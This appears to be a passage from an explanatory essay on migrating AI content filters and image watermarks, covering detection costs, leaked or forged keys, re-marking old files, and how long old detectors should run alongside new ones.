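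*Hybrid signature spectrums* (Bindel, Hale and colleagues, 2025), the draft of the same document, also describes simultaneous verification, in which a working verifier can't finish after checking only one signature. The pseudocode above imitates this by running all the detectors, but nothing in a watermark forces a partner's software to run them all.

### Computing cost and old files that lose their proof

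Each old version adds time to every check. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), which marks computer programs, reports a detection time of about 40 milliseconds per key. At that speed, checking twelve versions with one key each takes about half a second per file, and a million files a day take 133 hours of processing instead of the 11 needed for one version. This is manageable for a service that answers occasional questions, but it would be a much larger burden for a platform that scans every upload, especially with thousands of keys.

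Such a platform could run the old detectors only on disputed files. Its routine scans would then miss old marks and conflicts, so it should report routine results as "no new match" instead of "no match".

Turning off an old detector can deprive honest people of evidence. A news agency, for example, may need to show three years later that an image came from an AI model. The company running the detector can first let owners submit old files and receive a signed record with the date, the file's digest and its fingerprint.

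The company could also add the new watermark to old files. Li and colleagues do something similar when a publisher reissues an image, so that no old watermark has to survive a long series of edits. In a migration, though, an image with a forged old watermark could receive a genuine new one. The company should therefore re-mark only images that it can find in its own records. If it has no records, it should stop re-marking before the old watermark becomes forgeable, and if it learns of the forgery too late, it should not offer re-marking at all.

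### An immediate switch or a long overlap

The case for an immediate switch is strongest when attackers already know how to beat the old version. If the new filter has run in shadow mode on every route and catches everything useful that the old one catches, keeping the old filter would add only refusals and cost. For a watermark, the case is strongest if the key leaks a few weeks after launch, when few marked files exist and the company has a record of each. The company can then turn off the old detector at once, and owners of genuine files can rely on the records.

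A long overlap makes most sense for filters that work in different ways and rarely miss the same harmful requests. Under the both-pass rule, the older filter keeps strengthening the system for as long as the company can afford to run it. For watermarks, a long overlap makes most sense when nobody can forge the old mark and billions of published images carry it, because turning off its detector would destroy useful evidence and protect hardly anyone.

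Most migrations fall between these cases, but the company doesn't have to use the same overlap period for everything. It should stop letting the old filter approve requests alone as soon as the new filter runs everywhere, and stop the old encoder as soon as the new one works on each platform, because there is no strong reason to continue either. The old filter can remain as a second check while it still catches something, and the old detector can remain much longer if the verifier reports its matches separately.

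If a leak occurs during the overlap, the company should record the old mark as forgeable the same day and stop accepting it without outside evidence. A leak alone does not require turning off the detector. But if partners can't receive that update, or will keep treating every match as proof, withdrawing their copies of the detector is safer, even though some genuine old images will then go unrecognised.
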